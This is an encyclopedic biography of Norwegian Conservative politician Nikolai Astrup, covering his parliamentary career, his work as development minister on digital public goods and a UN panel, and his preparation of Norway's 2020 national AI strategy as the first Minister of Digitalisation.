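# Nikolai Astrup: Conservative politician and Norway's first Minister of Digitalisation

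## Education, party career and first years in the Storting, 1997–2018

Nikolai Astrup (born 1978) is a Norwegian politician from the Conservative Party (Høyre). Voters in Oslo have elected him to the Storting, Norway's parliament, at every election since 2009. Between January 2018 and October 2021 he served under Prime Minister Erna Solberg as Minister of International Development, then as Norway's first Minister of Digitalisation, and finally as Minister of Local Government and Modernisation. He shares his name with a painter (1880–1928).

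### Parties, lists and coalitions

For most of the post-war period Høyre has been the Labour Party's main rival on the right. *Nye muligheter*, its programme for 2005–2009, described the party's line as a "conservative policy of progress" based on the Christian cultural heritage, the rule of law and democracy. In practice the party has supported lower taxes, more room for private providers in public services and membership of the European Union. Norwegians were divided over membership and voted against it in 1972 and again in 1994. Before the 2025 election the party's Oslo branch was still promising tax cuts for businesses, as well as less red tape and at least 1,000 new police officers.

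Norwegians elect the Storting from party lists in 19 districts, including Oslo. Each local party ranks its candidates months before the election, and the seats it wins go to the names at the top, so candidates compete mainly for a high place on the list. Voters may renumber or strike out names, but a change in effect counts only if about half of the party's voters make it. In Oslo in 2009, fewer than 13 per cent of Høyre's voters altered their ballots at all.

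A minister cannot sit as a member of the Storting. The next available candidate on the same party list takes the seat as a substitute, so the party loses no votes when one of its members joins the government. Astrup's substitutes were Astrid Nøklebye Heiberg from January 2018, Camilla Strandskog from April 2020 and Eirik Lae Solberg for the government's last two weeks, according to the Storting's official biography, *Astrup, Nikolai*.

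In October 2013, Høyre and the Progress Party, which stands to Høyre's right, formed the minority government that Astrup would later join. The Liberal Party joined on 17 January 2018, and the Christian Democratic Party on 22 January 2019, which gave the coalition its first majority. A year later the Progress Party left, and Solberg presented a reshuffled minority cabinet on 24 January 2020. Astrup took up a new ministerial post on each of those three dates. Ministries had to be redistributed whenever a party joined or left, so his moves owed something to changes in the coalition as well as to his own standing.

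### London, consulting and *Minerva*

After a school year in Switzerland, Astrup took the International Baccalaureate in Oslo in 1997. He then earned a bachelor's degree in international relations at the London School of Economics and Political Science (LSE) (1997–2000) and interned at the World Health Organization in 1999. After graduating, he worked on strategy and business development at the consulting firm Arkwright for two years. He returned to the LSE in 2004, finished a master's degree in European politics and governance in 2005, and stayed another year as a research assistant.

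Through nearly all of this he was also editor-in-chief of the magazine *Minerva*, from 2001 to 2008. *Minerva* is associated with Norwegian liberal conservatism, which combines support for free markets with respect for inherited institutions. Members of the Conservative Students' Association in Oslo started it in 1924. Its best-known period ran from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, when a circle of editors, most of them students, used it to respond to the radical politics of their generation. Today it is a daily online newspaper with a quarterly print edition and some 3,400 subscribers, a small number even for Norway.

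Astrup's Norwegian title at *Minerva* was *ansvarlig redaktør*, the editor legally responsible for everything a publication prints. For much of his time there he also held a party post, chairing the Oslo Young Conservatives from 2002 to 2004 and working for Høyre's group in the Storting from 2006.

### Welfare after the welfare state

In 2004 Astrup co-wrote *Velferd etter velferdsstaten* ("Welfare after the welfare state") with Torbjørn Røe Isaksen, later a fellow minister in the Solberg government, and others. Unge Høyre, the party's national youth organisation, published the book, according to Sikt's *Nikolai Eivindssøn Astrup*, an entry in a research database on Norwegian politicians. That same year Unge Høyre's congress adopted a programme whose first chapter has the same title, so the chapter is a fair guide to the book's general line. However, the programme has no named author, and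 its proposals belong to the organisation and not to Astrup personally.

The programme, Unge Høyre's *Velferdsvalget* (2004), argued that the Norwegian welfare state was neither economically nor ethically sustainable. Its economic case was that 750,000 people of working age, in a country of 4.5 million, were sick, out of work, in rehabilitation or living on benefits, and that pension obligations came to 3,500 billion kroner, against an oil fund of about 800 billion. The ethical problem worried the young Conservatives more. They believed that each new entitlement made citizens a little more into clients of the state, who would lose the habit of looking after themselves and then of looking after each other. They gave school camps and hot school lunches as examples of entitlements that had gone too far.

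Their remedy was a "people's insurance" that would sort public services by how much responsibility the individual can take. The state would pay in full where people have little control over their situation: compulsory schooling, treatment for life-threatening and serious chronic illness, and up to two years of support for job-seekers. It would split the cost where people can afford part of it. For instance, upper secondary pupils would buy their own books, and patients whose illnesses lower their quality of life but are not life-threatening would pay a fee graded by income. People would mostly pay for the treatment of lesser ailments and much adult retraining themselves. University tuition would stay free because Unge Høyre saw it as a route to social mobility.

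Around this core stood a long list of reforms, several of them drastic by Norwegian standards:

- a flat income tax with a tax-free allowance of at least 100,000 kroner, and no wealth tax
- two unpaid days at the start of sick leave
- an end to the disability benefit, with subsidies for adapted jobs and an extended form of sick pay in its place
- the abolition of the county authorities and a sharp cut in the number of municipalities

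Sixteen years later Astrup became the minister responsible for those municipalities.

Unge Høyre was right that universal benefits send money to people who would manage without it, and a system can spend enormous sums and still leave the worst-off outside the labour market. The young Conservatives held that targeted help would leave the poor better off, but they also thought redistribution through progressive tax rates was hard to defend as fair. They gave no calculation to show that narrower benefits and a flat tax would together make the poor better off. The programme also contradicts itself on pensions. Its first chapter proposes a flat state pension of 100,000 kroner for everyone, with private saving for the rest, while its second proposes a public pension that rises with earnings from the first krone up to a ceiling, the kind of pension the first would abolish.

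In its programme, Unge Høyre wanted government to be "small, but strong" and accepted that a well-run welfare state helps an economy compete.

### The last safe place on the list

Astrup first ran for the Storting in 2005, at age 27. He was seventh on Høyre's list in Oslo, according to Oslo kommune's official count, *Stortingsvalget i Oslo 12 sept. 2005* (2005). The party won three seats, so he became its fourth substitute. The third seat went to Inge Lønning, a theologian and former rector of the University of Oslo.

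Astrup was a political adviser to Høyre's parliamentary group from 2006 to 2008, then to Erling Lae, Oslo's governing mayor and the most powerful Conservative in the city. (The governing mayor runs the city's cabinet, while a separate mayor chairs the council.) In 2008 Astrup also became vice chair of Oslo Høyre and chair of the national party's EU committee. He was advising Lae and serving in the Oslo branch's leadership when the branch chose its list for the 2009 election.

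Astrup beat Lønning, a sitting member forty years his senior, for fourth place on the list. Observers considered this the last safe place, and the press described him as a rising star.

"Safe" was a generous description, because Høyre held only three seats in Oslo at the time and had to gain one to win a fourth. It did so narrowly. Norway allocates a district's seats by dividing each party's vote by 1.4, then by 3, 5, 7 and so on, and giving the seats one at a time to the highest results. Oslo kommune's *Stortingsvalget i Oslo 14 sept. 2009* (2009) lists 69,999 votes for Høyre out of 323,116. Dividing Høyre's vote by 7, the divisor for a fourth seat, gives just under 10,000. This was the sixteenth-highest result in the city, so Høyre took the last of the sixteen ordinary district seats.

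The next party in line was Red, on the far left, whose 12,917 votes divided by 1.4 gave about 9,226. Red needed 14,000 votes to reach 10,000 and take the seat, which could have kept Astrup out of parliament. It fell short by 1,083 votes, or a third of one per cent of Oslo's voters. Statistics Norway's *Storting Election 2009. Party/electoral list to win last county seat* (2009) gives the same shortfall.

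This also explains why his official biography lists him for that term as "Member of Parliament no. 16 for Oslo". The number is the seat's position among all of Oslo's seats, whichever party won them, not his place on Høyre's list.

The result was less close in 2013, when Astrup stood second on Høyre's Oslo list, behind Ine Eriksen Søreide, who now leads the party. Høyre's share of the vote in the capital rose by 8.1 percentage points, and according to Oslo Høyre, its Storting seats increased from four to six.

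### Chair of Oslo Høyre

Oslo Høyre, the party's Oslo branch, elected Astrup chair in January 2012 to succeed Michael Tetzschner, and re-elected him in 2014 and 2016. He also sat on the Central Board, the party's national leadership, from 2012 to 2018.

As local party chair, Astrup used his speech to the annual meeting in January 2015 to rally members for that autumn's city election. According to Oslo Høyre's summary, *Nikolai Astrups tale til årsmøtet* (2015), he set the goal of making Oslo's schools the best in Europe and claimed the new waterfront districts as Høyre's idea. He said other parties talked about a green shift while Høyre was carrying one out "step by step". He also criticised Labour's Raymond Johansen over housing and closed by promising victory in the election.

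Høyre lost the 2015 city election in Oslo. Johansen became governing mayor that October, leading a coalition of the left and the Greens, and Høyre went into opposition after running the city since the 1990s. Astrup nevertheless remained chair of the party's Oslo branch.

### Committees and Europe

Astrup spent his first term, 2009–2013, on the Standing Committee on Energy and the Environment, one of the committees that review bills and government proposals before the full Storting votes. He was an opposition member while Labour's Jens Stoltenberg was prime minister. When Høyre came to power in October 2013, he became second vice chair of the committee and vice chair of the party's parliamentary group.

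The Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's biography, *Minister of Local Government and Modernisation Nikolai Astrup*, instead lists him as first vice chair of the committee and dates his World Health Organization internship to 1998. The parliament's own committee records are the better authority because they give start and end dates for each post.

In December 2015 he moved to the Standing Committee on Transport and Communications, and he became its chair on 12 January 2016. After the 2017 election he chaired the Standing Committee on Finance and Economic Affairs for exactly three months. That committee handles taxes and the state budget, and it is important under a minority government because the budget passes only if parties outside the cabinet agree to it.

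These titles show how much the party trusted him and how quickly that trust grew, but they are weaker evidence of what he achieved. A committee chair leads the proceedings and speaks with some authority but has only one vote, and members of a governing party spend much of their time defending what their ministers have already decided. He returned to both energy and finance after his years in government.

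European affairs were a more constant part of Astrup's work in the Storting. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area (EEA), which gives it access to the EU's single market in return for adopting the market's rules, on which it has no vote. Members of the Storting follow these affairs mainly through two bodies. One is a delegation that meets parliamentarians from the EU and from the other states of the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). Astrup was a substitute on the delegation in his first term and a full member from November 2013 to May 2016. The other is the European Consultative Committee, where the government consults members on EU rules before accepting them. He sat on the committee from 2013 to 2017.

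Outside parliament, Astrup argued for going further than the EEA. He chaired Høyre's EU committee until 2012 and sat on the board of the European Movement, which campaigns for Norwegian membership, from 2011 to 2013. In March 2011 the Norwegian branch of the Young European Federalists named him European of the Year. Polls showed strong opposition to EU membership in those years, so the cause was unlikely to win a Conservative many votes outside the party. It fit his two degrees, however, and gave him more practice in international negotiation than most members of a transport or finance committee get.

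On 17 January 2018 he gave up the finance chair and his place in the group leadership to become Minister of International Development. Ten days later Heidi Nordby Lunde succeeded him as chair of Oslo Høyre.

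## Minister of International Development, 2018–2019

When Astrup took office in January 2018, Norway had not had a separate development minister since October 2013. Solberg had given the work to her foreign minister. No Conservative had held the post before, according to *Norway* (2018), a report in the aid newsletter Development Today, and Astrup promised sweeping reforms of how Norway administers its aid. The country spends close to one per cent of its national income on aid, a share few other countries match.

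### A second minister in the Foreign Ministry

He had no ministry of his own. He worked inside the Ministry of Foreign Affairs alongside the foreign minister, Ine Eriksen Søreide. According to an official profile, the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Former Minister of International Development Nikolai Astrup*, he was responsible for three bodies:

- Norad, the aid agency, which manages grants and employs specialists in fields such as health and education
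- Norfund, the state's development finance institution, which invests in businesses in poor countries
- Norec, which arranges work exchanges with developing countries and still had its old name, Fredskorpset, when he took office

He also handled development cooperation through the UN, the World Bank, the regional development banks and global funds. He was responsible for aid to most of Africa, Asia and Latin America, but not to the Middle East, North Africa, Afghanistan or the area of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, which includes the former Soviet Union. Søreide kept responsibility for aid to Syria, the Palestinian territories and Ukraine, where aid is hard to separate from diplomacy.

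The promised reform began with Norad. Astrup wanted to move its specialists into the ministry, where he could consult them daily, and leave the agency to handle grants, according to Development Today's *Astrup plans to move development experts out of Norad* (2018). The opposition strongly resisted the plan. A minister without his own department needs experts within reach, but experts inside the ministry may find it harder to tell him that a project he favours is failing. Norad kept a role beyond grants, and by 2021 it was helping to run an international alliance for open-source technology that grew out of a cause Astrup had promoted.

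### Tablets in Malawi and a digital strategy

Astrup made digital technology his cause as minister. On 13 August 2018 he launched the first digital strategy for Norwegian aid. In the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' press release, *Digital strategy for development policy* (2018), he cited the World Bank's view that the world would miss the Sustainable Development Goals without new technology. UN member states adopted these 17 goals, which range from ending poverty to protecting the oceans, in 2015 with a deadline of 2030. Astrup also argued that poor countries could skip expensive stages of development, as when people who have never had a bank branch nearby start banking by mobile phone.

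Most of the projects in the strategy had begun before Astrup took office. Norway was already paying for a reading app for Syrian refugee children, a digital library and a health information system from the University of Oslo. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs admitted in the strategy that its support for such projects had often been "uncoordinated and fragmented". The government had asked every minister to promote digitalisation, so the decision to write a strategy was not wholly Astrup's.

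His own contribution was to try to turn this collection into a policy. He ordered action plans, starting with health and education, and directed ministry and embassy staff at all levels to consider digital solutions. He also announced a new programme, Digitalisation for Development, which would share Norway's experience of running public services online and might help partner countries set up population, property and business registers. Norway would join a World Bank fund for digital development in 2019. The strategy contained no budget for any of this, which makes it harder to assess.

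Astrup's favourite example came from Malawi, where he visited a primary school in April 2018. It had 19 teachers for almost 2,000 pupils. In one classroom without desks or chairs, children were learning to read and do sums on tablet computers that Norway had helped pay for. Each child used one for 30 to 60 minutes a week. Astrup wrote in his foreword to the strategy that pupils in the project had improved their reading by 100 per cent and their mathematics by 65 per cent. He put the gain in mathematics at 60 per cent in International Diplomat's *Interview with His Excellency Nicolai Astrup, Minister of International Development of Norway*, given in Geneva the following January. He said the comparison was with children outside the project, which by then covered 30,000 pupils.

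These large percentages mean little without a starting level, which Astrup did not give. A child who goes from reading four words a minute to eight has improved by 100 per cent but still cannot read a story. Still, when one teacher has a hundred pupils, even a modest gain from an hour a week is worth having. Astrup wrote that an app alone guaranteed nothing, and that countries also needed electricity, internet access and good teachers.

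### The Oslo health conference

Norway's health aid involved larger sums and drew sharper criticism. On 6 November 2018, Norway hosted a conference in Oslo with Burkina Faso, the World Bank and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation to raise money for the Global Financing Facility, a trust fund for the health and nutrition of women, children and adolescents in poor countries. The World Bank manages the fund and uses its grants to attract larger amounts from other sources. Donors pledged $1 billion, which the bank expected to link to another $7.5 billion of its own financing, according to the World Bank's *World leaders pledge US$1 billion to transform health and nutrition* (2018).

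Norway was already a funder, so Astrup was expanding a policy he had inherited. That week he wrote in the newspaper *Dagsavisen* that Norway had promised three billion kroner (about $350 million at the time) for better health systems in poor countries over the next few years. A summary appears in the Norwegian Government's list of his speeches and articles, *Tidligere utviklingsminister Nikolai Astrups taler og innlegg*. If all of the money went to the facility, it made up roughly a third of the total pledged in Oslo.

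The organisers had wanted $2 billion. Devex's *$1B for Global Financing Facility, notable absences* (2018), a report from a global development news site, also recorded worries that the facility would add another body to a crowded field and could push some countries deeper into debt, since much World Bank financing takes the form of loans.

Astrup's article had the headline "We can save 35 million lives by 2030". Three days earlier, global health experts had disputed that number in Development Today's *Doubts cast about GFF’s projection of 35 million lives to be saved* (2018). They said it relied on overly optimistic forecasts of how much poor countries' own governments would spend on health. The Global Financing Facility had used a figure of 38 million when it announced the conference. Astrup kept the 35 million, but presented it as a goal Norway would help to reach, not as the effect of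 Norwegian money. After donors gave half of what the organisers had asked for, the experts' position was the more convincing one.

### Investment, tax and plastic

As a Conservative, Astrup wanted private companies to play a larger part in development. In October 2018 several organisations published an appeal, "Investments at any price", in the left-wing newspaper *Klassekampen*. They asked how Norwegian aid that involves businesses protects human rights, and whether it follows the UN's guiding principles on the subject. Astrup replied three weeks later that sustainable growth needs investment. In November he, Søreide, the director of Norfund and the head of a business association added that more and more African leaders were asking for investment instead of aid. Such demand is a good reason to invest, but it leaves open how a state fund should check on the companies it backs.

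Nils Nordenstrøm, who led the Greens in Buskerud, argued that the government could not boast of its climate work abroad while Norway exported oil and gas. Astrup and the climate minister, Ola Elvestuen, responded by asking whether Norway should stop investing in solar, wind and hydropower in poor countries because it produced oil. Their question did not address the exports, which were Nordenstrøm's complaint, at least as the government summarised it.

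Astrup also took up taxation, which he knew from his months as chair of the finance committee. In August 2018 he and Mudassar Kapur, a member of that committee, wrote that one krone of aid for tax collection could bring a developing country 100 kroner in extra revenue if the country had the political will.

Marine litter is the clearest example of work that began while Astrup was minister. He told International Diplomat that Norway would spend 1.6 billion kroner over four years to fight plastic in the sea. He and his officials had looked for an organisation to do the work and found none, so they initiated a new fund at the World Bank, called PROBLUE. By his account, it had pledges of a billion kroner within six months. He wanted the fund to attract private and public investment in waste management, because uncollected rubbish ends up in rivers and then in the ocean. The pledges show that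 he could raise money quickly, but they do not measure how much plastic the fund has kept out of the water.

### The UN panel on digital cooperation

On 12 July 2018, a month before Astrup launched his digital strategy, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave him a second platform for it by announcing the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation. The announcement followed about a year of consultations with more than 120 member states, companies and civil society groups. Guterres thought technology was changing societies much faster than countries were learning to cooperate over it. Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat who helped lead the panel's secretariat, said in UN News' *UN chief pushes for greater benefits from new technology* that Guterres wanted to get away from the competitive spirit in talks on trade, data and security.

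The co-chairs were Melinda Gates of the Gates Foundation and Jack Ma, founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba. *UN Launches High-Level Panel On Digital Cooperation* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2018) lists the 20 members, including Vinton Cerf of Google, one of the designers of the internet, and the French economist Jean Tirole. Astrup was one of four serving ministers; the others were from Botswana, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Guterres gave the panel nine months to find gaps in policy and research and to propose ways for countries to cooperate better. The panel had a modest budget, and its proposals were not binding.

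Panel members served in a personal capacity, but Astrup's personal and official roles were hard to separate, since his ministry's strategy listed the panel among Norway's multilateral initiatives and the ministry promised in it that Norway would contribute actively. The panel met in New York in September 2018 and in Geneva in January 2019. On 22 January, the day after his visit to Geneva, Astrup became Minister of Digitalisation, and Dag-Inge Ulstein of the Christian Democratic Party succeeded him as Minister of International Development. Astrup remained on the panel, and in 2022 he was a candidate for an aid post at the OECD.

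### Digital public goods

Astrup brought the idea of digital public goods to the panel. Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can easily shut people out, as with street lighting. Software meets the first condition because copying it costs almost nothing, but it meets the second only if its owners allow everyone to use it. Astrup described digital public goods as open-source, "unlicensed" technology that anyone can use and develop further. The word "unlicensed" is slightly wrong, because open-source software has a licence that gives people the right to copy and change it.

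His main example was DHIS2, the health information system from the University of Oslo. Clinics enter figures on subjects such as births, vaccinations and malaria cases, and the system combines them so that a health ministry can see where disease is spreading or vaccines are running short. A government can install it without paying for a licence and adapt it to local needs. By early 2019 more than 100 countries used it, though Astrup remarked that Norway did not.

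The often-quoted figure of 2.3 billion is the number of people whose health services DHIS2 covers. The ministry's strategy referred to more than two billion "users", but the people who use the system are health workers and officials.

Astrup also saw a political use for such technology. He said in Geneva that China, the United States and India each had their own approach to the digital future, and that a shared platform could be a common denominator. Norway had asked UNICEF, the UN children's agency, to build a prototype.

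He made the economic case in a Devex article of 11 March 2019, written with his successor Ulstein, Mitchell Baker of Mozilla and Henrietta Fore, the head of UNICEF. *As the web turns 30, digital goods must reach the most vulnerable* (Ulstein, Astrup and colleagues, 2019) contrasted lucrative "smart tech" with equitable "good tech". Companies build what they can sell, but the people who would gain most from a reading app or a health record often cannot pay for one, so many good ideas go unfunded. The four also pointed out that 3.3 billion people did not use the internet, so free software would not reach them without better access.

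The article explains well why the market supplies too little of such software, but it is weaker on who should pay for it instead. It cites Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, as a rare example of a digital public good that could support itself. But most of Mozilla's income came from Google, which paid to be Firefox's default search engine. A health ministry's database has no such customer, and DHIS2 has depended on donors like Norway.

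### The panel's report and what came of it

The panel delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019. It made five sets of recommendations, covering an inclusive digital economy, skills and institutions, human rights, trust and security, and how countries cooperate. One aim was for every adult to have affordable access to digital networks by 2030.

On artificial intelligence, the panel wanted people to be accountable for the use of autonomous systems and able to explain the systems' decisions. It recommended audits and certification to check that these systems met engineering and ethical standards, and it said that nobody should delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. The panel offered these as principles and did not specify who would carry out the audits.

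In Recommendation 1B, the one closest to Astrup's own cause, the panel called for a broad alliance, involving the UN, to share digital public goods and pool data while respecting privacy. This matched what he had argued for in Geneva, though 20 people signed the report, and India and UNICEF were already doing similar work.

This recommendation was also the quickest to produce a concrete result. In December 2019 Norway, Sierra Leone, UNICEF and iSPIRT, an Indian software think tank, founded the Digital Public Goods Alliance. Norad and UNICEF hosted its secretariat. The alliance keeps a public register of products that meet a standard with nine indicators (Nordhaug and Harris, 2021, *5 Year Strategy (2021-2026)*). Its definition is stricter than Astrup's because a product must also protect privacy, do no harm and help to attain the Sustainable Development Goals. It is also broader, covering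 open data, standards, content and AI models as well as software. Nordhaug and Harris, who ran the secretariat, acknowledged that putting open-source software into use often costs about as much in the short term as leasing a commercial system, and that savings may come later.

Guterres based his June 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation on the panel's report, according to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. The panel had hoped for a "global commitment for digital cooperation" by 2020, according to IISD (2019), a research institute that follows UN negotiations, but member states did not adopt such an agreement, the Global Digital Compact, until September 2024. In Norway, Ulstein completed a white paper on digital aid that Astrup had begun. In the paper, the Norwegian Government drew on the 2018 strategy and the panel's recommendations, but found that efforts at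 home and abroad were often fragmented and uncoordinated.

The alliance has since recognised about 200 digital public goods, according to Digital Watch's *High Level Session 2*. That count shows how many products have met the standard but is little evidence of how much good they do. The pandemic was a better test of that. *Series Part 2* (Harris, 2020) reported that, after a pilot in Sri Lanka, more than 30 countries adopted a ready-made DHIS2 package for tracking COVID-19 within months. They could do so because their clinics and ministries already had the system, after years of work in Oslo and abroad that began long before Astrup took office.

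## Norway's first Minister of Digitalisation, 2019–2020

The Christian Democrats, who cared a good deal about foreign aid, got Astrup's job when they joined the government on 22 January 2019. Solberg moved him to the new post of Minister of Digitalisation. The Norwegian Office of the Prime Minister's *Changes in the Government* (2019) lists 22 members of the new cabinet, a record for Norway. Critics said Solberg was expanding the state when she should be shrinking it. She answered that there were no more ministries than before, according to a news report in SLDinfo's *Norwegian Cyber Strategy, 2019* (2019). There were still 15, but six now had two ministers, and Astrup was again the second minister in a ministry headed by someone else.

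Solberg also created the post of Minister of Public Security that day, after criticism in parliament over slow work on protection against terrorism. The reasons for having a digital minister were more general, and much of Astrup's agenda was settled before he started. In their coalition agreement, the Granavolden platform, the four governing parties had promised to speed up digitalisation of the public sector, work more closely with the municipalities on it and draw up ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence (AI). Paul Chaffey, a state secretary (deputy minister) in the Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation, went through these promises at a union conference in March. In his slides, *Digitalisering av offentlig sektor* (Chaffey, 2019), he also pointed to tighter public finances, rising expectations among citizens and problems that cut across agencies.

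### Powers in three ministries

Astrup's responsibilities lay in three ministries, each with its own senior minister. Norway Summit's *How is Norway positioned in terms of digitization & artificial intelligence*, a speaker profile, sets them out:

- policy on information and communications technology (ICT), in the Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation under Monica Mæland
- electronic communications, meaning telephone and broadband networks, and the National Communications Authority, in the Ministry of Transport and Communications under Jon Georg Dale of the Progress Party
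- Altinn (the portal through which businesses and citizens file forms with the authorities), ICT for business and funds for ICT research, in the trade ministry under Torbjørn Røe Isaksen, Astrup's co-author from 2004

He could set policy and steer the agencies in these areas, but elsewhere he had to persuade colleagues. The health minister controlled the rules on patient data, and the education ministers controlled research policy and university places. The justice and defence ministries led the work on cyber security, which also overlapped with the new public security post. Tekna, a union for science and technology graduates, wanted a clearer division of responsibility between Astrup and the public security minister, Ingvil Smines Tybring-Gjedde, according to a headline in Digi.no's *Digitaliseringsminister*.

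The AI strategy he later presented, which contained 51 measures, gives a rough indication of how much lay outside his reach. Stortinget's *Status tiltak fra KI-strategi 2020 (per september 2024)* (2024), an official status list, names the body responsible for each measure. The digital ministry had no part in 18 of them, more than a third, even though digitalisation had its own ministry by then.

### One digital public sector

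In 2019 the government issued *One digital public sector*, its digital strategy for the public sector for 2019–2025. The strategy included plans for a review of laws that hindered digitalisation and a programme, modelled on American and British ones, to help start-ups work with public agencies.

The most tangible rule for citizens was that the state should not ask them for information it already had. Chaffey had listed this among the government's principles in March. If the tax authorities already have a benefit applicant's income figure, for example, the benefits office should get it from them instead of asking the applicant for proof. In simple cases, a computer could grant the benefit without anyone handling the application.

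Sharing data between agencies is difficult partly because regulations define the same terms differently. The Norwegian Ministry of Local Government and Modernisation's *National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that "income" means different things to the tax and welfare administrations, and that the definition of a cohabitant varies between regulations. A computer that copied an income figure from one agency to the other would sometimes get the benefit wrong. Agencies also need legal authority to share confidential information. A law commission proposed a broader right to do so in 2019, an early step towards a law.

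Incentives were also a problem. Chaffey noted that the gains from innovation often go to a different body than the one that did the work. An agency that spends money opening its register may save another agency a great deal and itself nothing. The government's remedies included co-financing, and Chaffey's slides mention 125 million kroner for municipal ICT projects.

The new Norwegian Digitalisation Agency was to coordinate this work. The government formed it by merging Difi, the agency for public management and ICT, with Altinn, which had been part of the Brønnøysund Register Centre. It opened on 1 January 2020 with about 290 employees in Brønnøysund, Leikanger and Oslo, according to the budget bill for that year, reproduced in Digdir's *Vedlegg til Skate-sak 22/2019* (2019). The agency took over services that most Norwegians use, including the shared ID-porten login for public websites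 and a digital mailbox for letters from the authorities. It also coordinated the public-sector strategy.

This reorganisation was probably the most lasting administrative change of Astrup's year, since it combined two of his responsibilities, previously in separate organisations, in one agency that he oversaw. However, Difi's work on leadership and analysis went to an agency under the finance ministry, and public procurement was to follow later in 2020. The government called the new agency its foremost tool for faster and better coordinated digitalisation. It could advise public bodies, set common requirements and offer shared services, but each body remained responsible for its own changes, including any rebuilding of its computer systems.

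### Preparing the AI strategy

Astrup announced a national AI strategy on 5 February 2019, two weeks after taking office. The ministry then promised in a press release, *Norwegian government to introduce a national strategy for artificial intelligence* (2019), to finish the work within the year. Tore Tennøe, director of the Norwegian Board of Technology, an advisory body on new technology, said Norway was "far behind other countries" but could learn from them. His remarks appear in the Board's *Wanted knowledge promotion for AI*, which also criticised the government's long-term research plan for treating AI mainly as an example of digitalisation.

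Astrup met researchers, companies, employers and unions to collect advice. The ministry published the written submissions, which came from bodies such as the University of Oslo and Abelia, a business association with about 2,300 member companies in technology and knowledge industries. He also visited laboratories, including the research centre Simula in October 2019, where he heard about machine learning, robust networks and the management of big public ICT projects, according to SimulaMet's *Minister of Digitalisation Nikolai Astrup visited Simula*.

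During the preparation, the ministry found that official statistics did not show how many students were learning AI, so it asked the universities to count them. They reported more than 400 master's graduates a year with a clear AI profile between 2016 and 2019, though they may have defined "AI profile" differently.

The ministry presented the finished strategy on 14 January 2020, two weeks past its deadline. Astrup left the post ten days later, so others would carry out most of the strategy.

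### Definition and principles

The ministry took its definition of AI from an expert group set up by the European Commission. Under this definition, AI systems perceive their surroundings, interpret the information and choose the best action for reaching a given goal. Some can also adapt by analysing the effects of their earlier actions. This broad definition covers machine learning, in which a system finds patterns in data, as well as planning, search and parts of robotics. It also covers some systems that follow rules written by people, if the rules are complex enough.

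That last point mattered in Norway because every automated case-handling system in the public sector was then rule-based. Programmers had written the regulations into the software, so an agency could always explain why it had turned someone down, as Norwegian law requires. With machine learning, the reasons for a decision may be much harder to identify.

The same European expert group supplied the seven ethical principles that the government adopted for Norway:

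1. respect for human autonomy and control
2. safety and technical robustness
3. privacy and data protection
4. transparency, including the right to know when one is dealing with a machine
5. inclusion, diversity and equal treatment
6. benefit to society and the environment
7. accountability, with systems that outsiders can audit

The ministry accepted that the principles could conflict. When they did, developers should document their trade-offs, and if no trade-off was ethically acceptable, the project should not go ahead in its current form. This rule was strict, but the principles were only guidance. The ministry was wary of binding law at this stage because it could disrupt the market and hold back innovation. It relied on existing legislation, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and expected supervisory authorities to oversee AI in their own fields.

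The first principle is in some tension with the government's plans for the public sector. It gives people the right not to be subject to automated processing when a decision significantly affects them, yet the ministry wanted regulations that made fully automated decisions easier and left out unnecessary discretion. The two can be reconciled if machines handle only the simple or favourable cases, though somebody has to decide which cases those are.

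One of the strategy's examples shows why that matters. In 2018 the state student loan fund checked the residence of 25,000 students, 15,000 picked by a machine-learning system and 10,000 picked at random. The system was twice as effective as random selection at finding students who had not documented the residence information they had given. The random group makes this a fair test and better evidence than most of the strategy's success stories. The example does not cover how honest students fared when the system singled them out, but in its general discussion of such checks, the ministry did warn that agencies must consider the harm to people whom an algorithm wrongly flags.

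### The regulatory sandbox

The most concrete new measure was a regulatory sandbox for data protection, which lets companies and public bodies develop a product in consultation with the authority that will later supervise it. For example, a hospital that wants to train a system on patient records can ask the Norwegian Data Protection Authority how the privacy rules apply. It gets an answer while it can still change the design and before it has spent all its money, and the authority learns how the technology works. The ministry hoped the authority would then publish guidance for others with the same problem.

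The model came from the UK, where the Information Commissioner's Office had chosen ten organisations for free guidance. One was Heathrow Airport, which wanted to know whether it could use facial recognition at check-in and security.

Norway already had sandboxes for transport. A law in force from 2018 allowed trials of self-driving vehicles, and the maritime authorities had set up a test area for autonomous ships in 2016. Those schemes made exceptions to ordinary rules, whereas the data protection sandbox would mainly help people follow them. The Data Protection Authority welcomed the strategy the day it came out and said it was waiting for the sandbox proposal, according to MLex's *Norwegian data watchdog welcomes privacy safeguards in national AI strategy* (2020).

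### Risks and human control

Astrup was enthusiastic about AI. Telenor, the telecoms company, quoted him as saying it could affect society "on the same scale as the internet has". He wanted many more workers to have a basic grasp of AI, so the strategy included a free online course, *Elements of AI*. He also expected a research project at Oslo University Hospital to diagnose cancer more precisely than pathologists could. When he launched work on the strategy in 2019, he also said that "technology must serve people".

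In the strategy's foreword, Astrup asked who is responsible when an AI system makes a decision, what happens when autonomous systems cause harm, and how to keep the technology from reinforcing discrimination. He gave "transparency, explainability and cautious testing" as his guide in such dilemmas.

In the chapter on trustworthy AI, the ministry named four main difficulties. AI needs large amounts of data, while privacy law requires using as little personal data as possible. Bad data leads to bad results, so a face-recognition system trained on one ethnic group is unreliable for others. Some systems are "black boxes" whose reasoning nobody can follow. Finally, AI can act without human involvement, which raises questions about who answers for the consequences and how to limit that autonomy. Elsewhere the ministry mentioned manipulation of consumers, deepfakes, election interference and attacks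 on AI systems.

The chapter includes loss of human control among the risks only in the narrow sense that a system might make a particular decision, about a benefit or a ship's course, without a person able to check it. It does not discuss whether people could lose control of very capable AI altogether. For the early debate on autonomy, the ministry referred readers to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which come from a short story. It thought AI resembling human intelligence was "still a long way" off. The strategy did not cover defence, including autonomous weapons.

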